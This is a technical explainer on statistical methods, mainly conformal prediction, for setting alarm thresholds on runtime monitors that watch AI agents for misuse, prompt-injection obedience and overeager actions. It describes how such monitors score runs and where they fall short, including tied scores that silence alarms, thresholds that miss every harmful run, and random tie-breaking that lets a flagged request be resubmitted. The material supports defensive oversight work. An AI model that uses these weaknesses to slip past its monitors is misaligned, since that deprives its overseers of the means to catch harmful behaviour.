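# Finite-sample guarantees on false alarm rates for runtime AI behavior monitors

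## Monitors, alarms and calibration sets

A runtime monitor is a program that scores an AI system's behavior while the system is running and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. AI companies use these monitors to catch customers who misuse a model, as well as the model's own mistakes and misconduct. Any monitor will sometimes raise an alarm on harmless behavior, and how often it does so depends on the threshold. Conformal prediction is the best known of a family of statistical methods that set the threshold from a small collection of harmless examples and bound the false alarm rate in advance. The bounds hold however the scores are distributed, as long as later harmless behavior resembles the examples in a precise sense called exchangeability.

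Suppose a company lets its customers give software tasks to an agent, a language model with access to tools such as a command line, a web browser and an email account. The agent works in steps, such as reading a file, running a command or checking the result. A run is the complete sequence of steps on one task. On an ordinary day, the agent completes 50,000 runs with nothing wrong and perhaps a handful in which it leaks a password or obeys an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page. A monitor gives each run a score from 0 to 100, and a human reviewer reads the runs that score too high.

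### From behavior to alarm

A monitor reads a record of the agent's behavior, and its designers choose what that record includes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a coding-agent monitor that reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The engineers remove the agent's prose so that its arguments cannot lead the monitor to approve something dangerous.

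A fixed scoring function then turns the record into a number. Four kinds of scorer are in common use:

- A language-model judge is a second language model with instructions to read the record and rate it; the judge in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100, which its instructions liken to the probability that the run contains something unethical.
- A safety classifier is a model whose makers trained it to label content as safe or unsafe, and its score is the probability it assigns to the "unsafe" label.
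- A probe is a very small model that reads the internal activations of the monitored model, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.
- A process reward model grades a chain of reasoning step by step, usually for correctness.

These monitors differ most in cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking all traffic with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost. A probe adds almost nothing, because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. Their work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models.

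Write S for the score of a run and t for the threshold. With higher scores meaning more suspicion, the monitor raises an alarm when S > t. (Some authors turn the scale around. In Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a low score is the bad sign and the alarm sounds when the score drops below the threshold. The mathematics is the same.)

The operator decides what happens after an alarm. In the running example, a person reads the run. Schirmer and colleagues also mention halting the output or passing it to a stronger checker. Anthropic's monitor blocks the command and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, a human takes over. Kramár and colleagues test a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe classifies cases that score above the upper threshold or below the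 lower one, and a language model classifies the rest.

### Two rates and a budget

A run is benign if it is not an instance of the behavior the monitor is meant to catch. The false alarm rate is the probability that a benign run triggers an alarm, P(S > t | benign). The detection rate is the probability that a harmful run triggers one, P(S > t | harmful). Machine-learning papers usually call the false alarm rate the false positive rate, and call the detection rate recall or power.

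Suppose the company tries its monitor on 2,000 benign runs and 40 harmful ones. A threshold of 80 flags 30 benign runs and 28 harmful ones, so the observed false alarm rate is 1.5% and the observed detection rate is 70%. Raising the threshold to 90 reduces the counts to 10 and 16, or 0.5% and 40%. A higher threshold can never raise either rate, so the operator reduces false alarms by accepting more missed detections. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor blocked 8.5% of benign actions. Adding a slower second stage cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions that the monitor missed from 6.6% to 17%.

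The alarm budget, written α, is the highest false alarm rate that the operator will accept. To stay within it, the operator sets the threshold using a calibration set of n benign runs that were not used to train the scorer. The set needs no harmful runs, because the false alarm rate concerns only benign behavior. This helps because harmful examples can be very scarce (Anthropic had 52 real cases of overeager actions to test on, against 10,000 samples of ordinary traffic). But a guarantee based on benign runs alone doesn't ensure that the monitor detects harmful behavior, since even a monitor that never raises an alarm would stay within any budget.

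Someone also has to confirm that the calibration runs are benign, and this can distort the sample. In *ConformalGuard*, a study of email screening, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) note that confirmed-legitimate examples are not a random sample of all legitimate traffic, because they come from particular sources, such as cases that an automatic filter cleared or that an analyst happened to review.

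### What a false alarm costs

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the company's 50,000 benign runs a day produce 500 needless reviews. At 1.5%, they produce 750. Bista and colleagues use the same figures for a security team that screens email, and remark that an error of half a percentage point is easy to overlook in an ordinary evaluation. In a test on 200 benign runs, it would mean three alarms instead of two. But at the company, if each review takes ten minutes, it raises the daily work from about 83 hours to 125, or from ten full-time reviewers to nearly sixteen.

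Reviewers also get used to harmless cases. Anthropic built its monitor partly because users of the coding agent were approving 93% of its permission requests and, over time, stopped looking closely at what they approved. The danger is greater where real harm is rare, because most alarms can then be false even when the false alarm rate is low (precision and the false discovery rate measure how many alarms are true or false).

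False alarms that block something outright hurt the customer. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning's Razor* that a safety filter which wrongly stops 10% of ordinary queries will drive people off the service, and that real deployments often need rates below 1%. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) allowed a higher rate, setting their probe to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign examples. The harm from a given false alarm rate depends on what the alarm triggers. Anthropic considers that even 0.4% would be a serious problem on long tasks if every false alarm ended the session, but tolerable if the agent only had to retry once.

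### Why a good ranking is not enough

Researchers often summarize a scorer's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 1 means the scorer separates harmful from benign cases perfectly.

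A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 92% of the company's benign runs score below 50, and the other 8%, which involve legitimate work on passwords and access keys, all score 99. Every harmful run scores 90. A harmful run then outscores a random benign run 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But with a false alarm budget of 5%, the threshold cannot go below 99, because anything lower would flag the whole 8%. At 99 the monitor catches no harmful runs, though with a budget of 10% it could catch all of them. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but the operator uses only one, set high enough that few benign runs score above it.

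*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar case. Gao trained a probe to predict whether an agent would carry out an attacker's planted instruction, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.92. With its threshold set for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance for a proper test, so the result is formally inconclusive. Still, if the probe could catch even 8% of such cases, and the cases were independent, it would miss all 38 only about one time in 24.

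The drop is often less severe. Chegini and colleagues trained a safety classifier that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. At its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe text, averaged over nine data sets, while flagging 15.3% of safe text. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught 13.8%. The written reasoning had pushed scores toward the extremes, so misclassified safe texts scored about as high as unsafe ones, and no threshold could separate them. Without the reasoning step, the classifier caught 40.0% at the same 1% false alarm rate.

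### Why a tuned threshold carries no promise

A threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within a 5% budget on validation data, examples that the developers held back from training, can still exceed that budget on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this in a simulation where they could calculate the true rate. Benign scores came from a bell curve centered on 0 and harmful scores from one centered on 2. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, about half of them benign, and applied the obvious rule to each, choosing the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the benign points triggered an alarm. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false alarm rate of 5% or less. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did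 no better.

This happens because some samples of benign runs contain, by chance, fewer high scores than is typical, and a threshold fitted to such a sample comes out too low. Since the rule aims exactly at 5%, the true false alarm rate ends up above 5% about as often as below it. The true rate typically differs from the target by about one percentage point with 500 benign examples and by more than two points with 100, which is a large error for a 5% target.

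Reusing the data makes the problem worse. If a team tries twenty sets of instructions for its language-model judge and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms on the validation set, that one probably did well partly because of quirks in the set. Bista and colleagues therefore prescribe a strict order: train the scorer, validate it, freeze it, calibrate the threshold on separate benign data, then deploy. Any later change to the scorer, even a small one, requires collecting fresh benign examples, scoring them with the new version and setting the threshold again.

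A separate calibration set removes the bias from reusing data, but the threshold still depends on which runs happen to be in that set. Conformal and order-statistic methods account for this by using the ranks of the calibration scores to set a threshold with a built-in margin. The conformal p-value expresses a new run's rank among those scores as a number between 0 and 1.

### Independence and exchangeability

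Any such margin depends on an assumption about how the calibration runs relate to later runs. The most familiar assumption is that the scores are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Scores are independent if learning some of them does not change the probabilities for the others, and identically distributed if they all follow the same probability distribution.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d., because i.i.d. scores are always exchangeable but exchangeable scores need not be independent. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) defines variables as exchangeable if, for any collection of values they might take, all orderings of those values are equally likely. This means that shuffling the cases doesn't change their joint distribution.

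Random draws without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. Suppose a log holds ten runs, two with high scores and eight with low ones, and an analyst picks two at random, one after the other. The chance that the second has a high score is 1/9 if the first has a high score and 2/9 if the first has a low one, so the draws are not independent. They are exchangeable because the order of the scores doesn't change their probability. The chance of high then low is 2/10 × 8/9 and the chance of low then high is 8/10 × 2/9, both of which equal 8/45.

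Suppose the score is the number of password files that the agent has opened so far in a run. The scores are then neither independent nor exchangeable. Each count depends on the one before it, and the count never falls, so the sequence 0, 1, 2 is possible but 2, 1, 0 is not. The steps of a single run are often like this, which is one reason to calibrate on whole runs.

In the running example, exchangeability means that if someone shuffled the n calibration runs together with the next benign run, no one could tell from the scores which run was new. An operator who calibrates in March and gives the agent a new tool in April can no longer assume exchangeability, even if all the runs are independent. Some of the guarantees require only exchangeability, while others require full independence.

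*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains two terms that recur in this literature. "Distribution-free" means that a guarantee holds whatever distribution the data come from. An operator who assumed a bell curve might set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average benign score, expecting 1% of benign runs to exceed it. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, with most runs near zero and a long tail of higher scores, 3.6% would exceed it. "Finite-sample" means that the guarantee holds at the number of examples the operator has. Much of classical statistics gives approximations that become accurate only as the sample grows.

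Both properties follow from the ranks of the scores. If 99 calibration runs and one new benign run are exchangeable, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The probability that the new run scores strictly above all the others is therefore at most 1 in 100, whatever the distribution of the scores.

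## Setting the alarm threshold from ranked scores

The reasoning about the highest of 100 scores applies to every other rank. Suppose the company has scored n benign calibration runs and then scores a new benign run. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank. With 100 calibration runs, the new score is in the top five of 101 with probability 5/101, or 4.95%. An operator who wants a false alarm rate of at most 5% can therefore raise an alarm whenever a new run ranks in the top five.

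### The conformal p-value and its guarantee

The formula for the conformal p-value is:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

If the new run outscores every calibration run, p is 1/(n + 1), the smallest value it can take. If every calibration run scores at least as high as the new one, p is 1. The monitor raises an alarm when p ≤ α. As long as the new benign score is exchangeable with the calibration scores,

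P(p ≤ α | benign) ≤ α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this in several ways, one of which starts from the n + 1 scores without specifying which run produced each. Exchangeability means that each score, counting ties separately, is equally likely to be the new run's. Let r be α(n + 1) rounded down. The monitor raises an alarm only when at most r of the scores, including the new run's, are at least as high as the new run's. Call any score that would meet this condition an alarm score. Every alarm score is at least as high as the lowest alarm score, so there are at most r of them. The chance that the new run has one is therefore at most r/(n + 1), which is at most α.

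The proof holds even if some scores are equal. When all the scores differ, exactly r of the n + 1 scores count as alarms, so the false alarm probability is exactly r/(n + 1), which falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1). *GridAnchor* (2026), which describes a system for checking what AI agents claim about a power grid, gives the same upper and lower bounds for that system's alarms.

A p-value of 0.01 means that only about 1% of benign runs look this suspicious, not that the run has a 99% chance of being harmful. Since harmful runs are so rare at the company, nearly all the runs with p-values that low will be benign. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the false alarm rate with one particular set can exceed α.

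### Why the formula adds one

The extra one in the numerator and denominator counts the new run itself, which is ranked together with the n calibration runs. Leaving it out, and using the plain share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one, can push the false alarm rate over budget. With 100 calibration runs and a 5% budget, the monitor would then raise an alarm whenever five or fewer calibration scores were at least as high as the new one. That covers the top six ranks out of 101, so the false alarm probability would be 5.94%.

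Smaller calibration sets and tighter budgets make the error much worse. With 20 calibration runs and a budget of 1%, a new run that outscores all 20 gets a plain share of zero and triggers an alarm. This happens to one benign run in 21, or 4.8%, nearly five times the budget. Reducing the budget to 0.01% wouldn't lower that rate, because zero is below any budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Phipson and Smyth with showing how badly this omission can inflate false alarms in permutation tests, the wider family of methods that includes the conformal p-value.

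The correction can also be expressed as a stricter target on the calibration set. The operator lets only a share α − (1 − α)/n of the n calibration runs score above the threshold, instead of α. For 100 runs and a 5% budget, this share is 4.05%, so at most four runs may score above the threshold instead of five. With 1,000 runs, the limit is 49 instead of 50. The correction moves the threshold by at most one place in the ranking, which matters a lot with 20 runs and very little with 10,000.

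### The same rule as a threshold

The operator can sort the calibration scores once and use the r-th largest as a fixed threshold t, where r is again the whole part of α(n + 1), instead of calculating a p-value for every run. This works because p ≤ α exactly when the new score is higher than t. If the new score is higher than t, at most r − 1 calibration scores can equal or exceed it, so p is at most r/(n + 1), which is no more than α. If it isn't higher, at least r calibration scores equal or exceed it, so p is at least (r + 1)/(n + 1), which is above α.

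Suppose the company calibrates on 100 runs with a budget of 5%, and the highest scores are 97, 94, 91, 88, 86, 85 and 81. Since 0.05 × 101 = 5.05, r is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-highest score, 86.

| New score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0 | 1/101 = 0.0099 | yes |
| 87 | 4 | 5/101 = 0.0495 | yes |
| 86 | 5 | 6/101 = 0.0594 | no |
| 83 | 6 | 7/101 = 0.0693 | no |

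Many papers take the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Here k is 96, and the 96th smallest of 100 scores is also the fifth largest.

The p-value is still useful when an operator wants several levels of response. Bista and colleagues clear an email automatically if its p-value is above 0.10 and block it if the p-value is 0.005 or less. Emails in between go to an analyst or a specialist for review. One calibration set serves all the levels. At most 10% of legitimate emails should get any response, and at most 0.5% should be blocked.

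Thresholds of this kind are much older than language models. Gao notes that researchers in Neyman-Pearson classification, where the goal is to detect as much as possible within a fixed limit on false alarms, were already using ranked scores and calculating minimum sample sizes. Angelopoulos and colleagues list Wilks's tolerance regions from the early 1940s among the forerunners of conformal prediction.

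### How small a budget the examples allow

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an operator needs at least 1/α − 1 benign examples before any run can trigger an alarm. That is 19 examples for a budget of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer examples, r is zero, the usual convention sets the threshold to infinity, and the monitor never raises an alarm. To keep needless reviews to no more than 50 a day from its 50,000 benign runs, the company needs a budget of 0.1% and so at least 999 runs confirmed to be benign.

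At exactly the minimum size, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one odd run can determine it. This remains true until there are enough examples for r to reach 2. With a 1% budget and no ties, 99 examples give a false alarm probability of exactly 1%. With 198 examples, r is still 1, but the threshold is now the highest score in a larger set. The false alarm probability therefore falls to 1/199, about 0.5%, and the monitor probably misses more harmful runs. With the 199th example, r becomes 2 and the probability returns to 1%. An operator who wants to use the whole budget should choose n so that α(n + 1) is a whole number.

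The minimum number of clean examples applies separately to each group that has its own threshold. *GridAnchor* calibrates within six classes of claims, including those about load, voltage and storage, so that the bound holds for each class and not just for all claims together. With a 1% limit on false alarms, six classes need at least 99 clean examples each, or 594 in total.

Some methods give smaller p-values from the same data but weaken the guarantee. The software package presented in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) can fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores instead of ranking them. The curve extends beyond the highest observed score, so p-values can be arbitrarily small. Hennhöfer et al. warn that these p-values are no longer conformal and have no finite-sample guarantee, because the smallest ones depend on the shape of the curve where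 there are no data.

### Tied scores

Language-model judges tend to answer in round numbers, which produces large groups of tied scores. When Bista and colleagues asked two models for the probability that an email was malicious, one used only 11 different values over thousands of emails and the other used only 10.

The rule remains valid when scores tie because it counts every tie against raising an alarm. A calibration score equal to the new one counts as "at least as high", so it raises the p-value. Suppose that, of 100 calibration runs, three score 95, twelve score 90 and the rest score 80 or less. The fifth largest score is 90, so only runs above 90 trigger an alarm. A new run at 95 has a p-value of 4/101, or about 4%, while a run at 90 has 16/101, or about 16%. No score on the judge's scale gives a p-value in between, so an operator with a budget of 15% gets the same threshold as one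 with a budget of 4% and leaves most of the larger budget unused. Raising an alarm at 90 as well would use more of it, but would have flagged 15 of the 100 calibration runs.

Ties can even stop a monitor from ever raising an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two monitors that warn when an agent's run is heading for failure, with successful runs treated as benign. The first is a neural network with finely graded scores. The second is a simplified version that engineers can inspect. It assigns each step of a run to one of a few states (at most 34 on the web-browsing tasks), each with a fixed risk score. A run's score is the highest it reaches at any step. The web-browsing tasks had 136 successful calibration runs and a false alarm budget of 10%, so at most 12 of those runs could score above the threshold. But in all 15 versions that the researchers trained, between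 15 and 62 of the runs had passed through the riskiest state, so the threshold equaled the top score and no run could exceed it.

The neural network, calibrated in the same way, caught between 51% and 66% of failed runs on these tasks, depending on how far ahead it had to predict. The simplified monitor ranked moments of a run almost as well, with 90% to 97% of the network's average precision (a measure of ranking quality), so poor ranking does not explain why it raised no alarms. On a second benchmark, Huang and colleagues divided the runs into 80 or more states instead of about a dozen. The number of versions that raised no alarms fell from 13 out of 24 to one, although ranking quality hardly changed.

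An operator who can't get finer scores can break ties at random. Let G be the number of calibration scores strictly above the new one, E the number equal to it, and U a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The randomized p-value is

p = (G + U × (E + 1)) / (n + 1).

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this value is at most α with probability exactly α, so the monitor uses its full false alarm budget. In the example with 15 high-scoring calibration runs, a new run at 90 has G = 3 and E = 12. With a 5% budget, the run triggers an alarm when U is below about 0.158. The monitor therefore flags every run at 95 and about 16% of the runs at 90.

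In the email study, at a budget of 1%, random tie-breaking raised one model's detection rate from 56.4% to 80.0%. But 17.2% of the model's decisions then depended on the random number, and repeating the procedure with different random numbers changed the outcome for 7.0% of emails. Bista and colleagues kept the deterministic rule so that the same email always receives the same treatment. With an AI monitor, random tie-breaking would also let a user whose request triggers an alarm resubmit it in the hope of avoiding the alarm.

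Randomization also gets around the minimum sample size. With ten calibration runs and a 5% limit on the false alarm rate, the deterministic rule never raises an alarm. The randomized rule raises one for 55% of the runs that outscore all ten, which gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5% if there are no ties. But it ignores the other 45%, however suspicious they look, which many operators would not want. Collecting more examples or having the judge give finer scores is usually the better remedy.

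### What must stay fixed

The proof treats the new run and the calibration runs alike, which is justified only if the same procedure scores them all. Freezing the scorer before calibration therefore means fixing everything that can affect a score. This includes the model's version, prompt, and sampling settings, the parts of the record it reads, and the aggregation rule that combines step scores into a score for the run.

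The calibration runs must be kept out of the training data for the same reason. A probe trained on a run as a benign example will usually give that run a lower score than a new benign run, so the threshold would be too low. The training and calibration data can still be related. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the calibration runs and the new run only need to be exchangeable given the training data. An operator can achieve this by splitting one collection of exchangeable runs into training and calibration sets.

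Changing how runs are scored after calibration also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the company calibrates on the average step score in each run, gets a threshold of 40, and then switches to the highest step score without recalibrating. The highest score in a run is never below the average, so false alarms can only become more frequent, and the old calibration does not limit the increase. The same problem arises if the vendor of a language-model judge updates the model without telling its customers.

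A scorer can be random as long as it scores every run by the same random process. A judge that samples its answers might give the same run a 70 today and an 80 tomorrow, but the scores stay exchangeable if it rates each run once under the same settings. Averaging three answers is also fine if the operator does the same for the calibration runs. The guarantee would break if the operator kept the highest of three scores for each new run but used a threshold based on single scores.

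### Calibrating on harmful examples instead

A threshold based on benign runs does not guarantee any level of detection. A scorer that ignores the agent's behavior and assigns each run a random number would satisfy the guarantee at a 5% false alarm limit, but it would catch only about 5% of harmful runs.

An operator who cares more about missed detections can calibrate on harmful runs instead of benign ones. Let N be the number of harmful calibration runs and ε the highest acceptable probability of missing a harmful run. The monitor raises an alarm when a score is at or above the r-th lowest harmful calibration score, where r is ε(N + 1) rounded down. If a new harmful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that it scores below this threshold is at most r/(N + 1), which is at most ε.

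Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, use the swapped guarantee to warn test pilots, who fly aggressive maneuvers in aircraft with only partly known handling and need time to abort. The researchers simulated a rudder maneuver with randomly varied aircraft properties until they had 50 flights in which the sideways acceleration reached an unsafe 0.5 g. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, then checks whether that state is closer to those of past unsafe flights or past safe ones. The 50 unsafe flights serve as both comparison points and the calibration set, so the researchers compute each flight's calibration score by comparing it with the other 49. They therefore don't need the separate calibration set that a fixed scorer would require.

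On Feldman and colleagues' scale a low score means danger, so they count from the other end. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the monitor alerts the pilot when the score is at or below the 46th lowest of the 50 scores. They repeated the procedure with ten sets of unsafe flights and tested it on 500 further simulated flights. The share of unsafe flights without a timely alert stayed below the chosen limit. One of four alternative scorers slightly exceeded its limit, which they attribute to averaging over a small number of repetitions. The bound applies to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's properties are like another random draw from the simulator.

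The guarantee now covered misses but not false alarms. A version of the monitor that compressed the flight data with a general-purpose method, instead of predicting the next state, also kept misses within the limit but raised false alarms much more often.

The swap is harder to use for AI monitors because operators have few confirmed harmful runs. A 5% limit on misses needs at least 19, so Anthropic's 52 real cases of overeager actions would be enough for that limit but not for a 1% limit. The guarantee also requires future harmful runs to resemble the known ones, which is doubtful when attackers change their methods to avoid detection.

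With enough examples of successes and failures, an operator can set limits on both false alarms and missed or late alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robots, using successful episodes to check false alarms and failed ones to check whether the alarm comes in time. Its procedure tests each candidate threshold against both limits and, among those that pass, picks the one that gives early alarms for the most failures in the calibration data. If the scores of successes and failures overlap too much, no threshold passes and the procedure returns none.

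## How far one small calibration set can be trusted

The bound in the last section averages over the random draw of both the calibration set and the next benign run. But the company draws only one calibration set, uses it to fix one threshold, and applies that threshold to 50,000 benign runs a day, perhaps for months. If the threshold is too low, it stays too low for all of those runs.

The true false alarm rate of a threshold, R, depends on the calibration set used to choose the threshold. An average guarantee limits the mean of R over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so E[R] ≤ α. A high-confidence guarantee limits R for the set the operator actually drew, except with a small probability δ, so P(R > α) ≤ δ. Statisticians call the first kind marginal and the second calibration-conditional, training-conditional or PAC ("probably approximately correct").

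A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets allows very bad results for some of them. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case, in which a share α of data sets gives a 100% error rate and the rest give 0%, so the average is still α. If α is 5%, one operator in twenty would get an alarm on every run. Thresholds set from ranked scores perform much better than this when the scores are independent.

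### The distribution of the true false alarm rate

Suppose the benign scores are independent and continuous, so ties never occur. A run's tail position is the share of all benign runs that score higher. For example, a run that 3% of benign runs outscore has a tail position of 0.03. Whatever the distribution of the scores, 3% of benign runs have a tail position below 0.03, 10% below 0.10, and so on, so benign tail positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

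The threshold is the r-th largest calibration score, which has the r-th smallest tail position. That tail position is R itself, because R is the share of benign runs that score above the threshold. R therefore exceeds some value x exactly when fewer than r of the n calibration runs have tail positions of x or less. Each run does so independently with probability x, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

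P(R > x) = P(Bin(n, x) ≤ r − 1).

This is the upper tail of a beta distribution, Beta(r, n − r + 1). The distribution has mean r/(n + 1), the false alarm probability from the last section, and variance r(n − r + 1) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)). As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the usual conformal guarantee controls only the mean, but how often an operator draws a bad calibration set depends on the tail.

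With 100 calibration runs and a 5% budget, r is 5. The true false alarm rate R has a mean of 4.95% and a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. It exceeds 5% for 44% of calibration sets and exceeds 8.9% for one set in twenty. At 8.9%, the company would have 4,450 needless reviews a day, when it had planned for at most 2,500.

A larger calibration set hardly changes how often the false alarm rate exceeds the 5% budget, but it makes the excess much smaller. With 1,000 runs, the threshold is the 50th highest score. 48% of calibration sets still give a rate above 5%, but only one in twenty gives a rate above 6.2%.

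Smaller budgets require more calibration runs for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues note that the standard deviation of R, relative to its mean, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nα). Here nα is about the number of calibration runs at or above the threshold. With five such runs, the true rate typically differs from its mean by more than 40% of that mean, and with 100, by about 10%. Reaching 100 takes about 2,000 calibration runs for a 5% budget, 10,000 for 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%.

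Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2018, revised from a 2012 conference paper) reports an experiment that shows this spread. Vovk shuffled a public collection of 4,601 emails eight times, each time using 2,602 to train a spam scorer, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The calibration and test sets each contained about 600 legitimate messages. With a 5% limit on the error rate for legitimate messages, the observed rate averaged 5.1% but ranged from 3.7% to 6.9% across the eight shuffles.

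Some of that range comes from the test sets. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) stresses that results vary because both the calibration set, which fixes the true rate, and the test set used to measure it are finite. Here each contributes a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, or 1.3 points combined. The eight results also have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, but with only eight overlapping splits, such close agreement is partly luck.

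### Choosing a stricter rank

To get a high-confidence guarantee, the operator sets the threshold higher in the same sorted list of scores. The probability that the r-th largest score gives a true false alarm rate above budget is P(Bin(n, α) ≤ r − 1). The operator uses the largest r for which this probability is at most δ, because a larger r means a lower threshold and more detections.

Suppose there are 100 calibration runs, with α = 5% and δ = 5%. A threshold set at the highest score fails with probability 0.6%, at the second highest with probability 3.7%, and at the third highest with probability 11.8%. Only the third exceeds δ, so r is 2. In the earlier example, where the top scores were 97, 94, 91, 88 and 86, the threshold rises from 86 to 94. A new run that scores 90 would have triggered an alarm under the average guarantee but no longer does.

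Gao states the same rule for agent monitors using the beta distribution, choosing the largest r for which R stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025), which detects images unlike those in a reference collection, keeps the conformal p-value and searches for a stricter cutoff. In the company's case, the monitor would raise an alarm when p ≤ 2/101 instead of p ≤ 5%. All three versions give the same alarms. They remain valid when scores tie, as long as the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold. Ties then make the true rate lower than the formula suggests.

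The extra margin costs detections, especially with few examples. The following table uses a 5% budget and 95% confidence.

| Calibration runs | Threshold for average guarantee | Rate that one set in twenty exceeds | Threshold for high-confidence guarantee | Mean false alarm rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th highest | 8.9% | 2nd highest | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50th highest | 6.2% | 39th highest | 3.9% |
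| 10,000 | 500th highest | 5.4% | 464th highest | 4.6% |

How many detections the operator loses depends on the scorer. With 100 runs, the stricter rank lowers the false alarm rate from 4.95% to 1.98% on average. In the bell-curve simulation by Tong and colleagues, that reduces the detection rate from 64% to 48%. With 10,000 runs, the stricter rank reduces the detection rate by only about one percentage point.

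### The minimum number of examples

The strictest threshold available is the highest calibration score. Its true false alarm rate exceeds α only if none of the n calibration runs falls in the top share α of benign scores, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. A high-confidence guarantee is therefore possible only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Budget α | Average guarantee | High confidence, 95% | High confidence, 99% |
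|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small budgets, 95% confidence takes about 3/α examples, three times as many as the average guarantee. (Tong and colleagues give the same formula but swap two of their worked examples. It yields 29 for a 10% budget at 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% budget at 90% confidence.)

With fewer examples than the minimum, even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold to provide the guarantee, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that no lower score can provide it either. The operator must then abstain, which means deploying no threshold under that guarantee. This happened in one test of Gao's monitor, which had only 23 independent benign examples, too few even for a 10% budget. Operators should report when they abstain, so that the absence of false alarms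 isn't mistaken for success.

Instead of abstaining, the operator can make a weaker promise. With 40 benign runs and the highest score as the threshold, it could claim 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 7.2%, or 87% confidence that it is at most 5%. The operator should choose between these claims before looking at the scores. Picking a threshold to suit the data would bring back the tuning problem the calibration set was meant to avoid.

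The minimum number of examples is also a poor target for data collection. With 59 examples, the minimum for a 5% false alarm budget at 95% confidence, the threshold must be the highest calibration score. The false alarm rate then averages 1.7%, about a third of the budget. Using the second-highest score requires at least 93 examples.

### From tolerance limits to alarm thresholds

Bian and Barber trace this calculation to work by Wilks in 1941 and Wald in 1943 on tolerance limits. These limits are calculated from a sample and, with a chosen probability, contain at least a chosen share of the population. Bates and colleagues give the example of a region that contains at least 80% of the population with probability 99%. An alarm threshold with a high-confidence guarantee is a one-sided tolerance limit for benign scores.

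Vovk recounts that classical statisticians already distinguished the two guarantees. Their "expectation" tolerance regions contain the right share of the population on average, while a second kind cont

ain it with a stated probability. Vovk showed that inductive conformal prediction, the version with a separate calibration set, produces regions of both kinds. Any threshold that meets the average guarantee at one level also meets a high-confidence guarantee at a looser level, which the operator can calculate. The company's threshold, the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, has an average false alarm rate of 4.95% and, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 8.9%.

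Tong and colleagues arrived at the rule through work on Neyman-Pearson classification. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces scores, from logistic regression to random forests. It trains the classifier on half the examples from the class whose error rate matters most and all the examples from the other class, then uses the held-out half to set the threshold. On the simulated data sets where ordinary tuning exceeded the 5% limit about half the time, the algorithm stayed within it at least 95% of the time.

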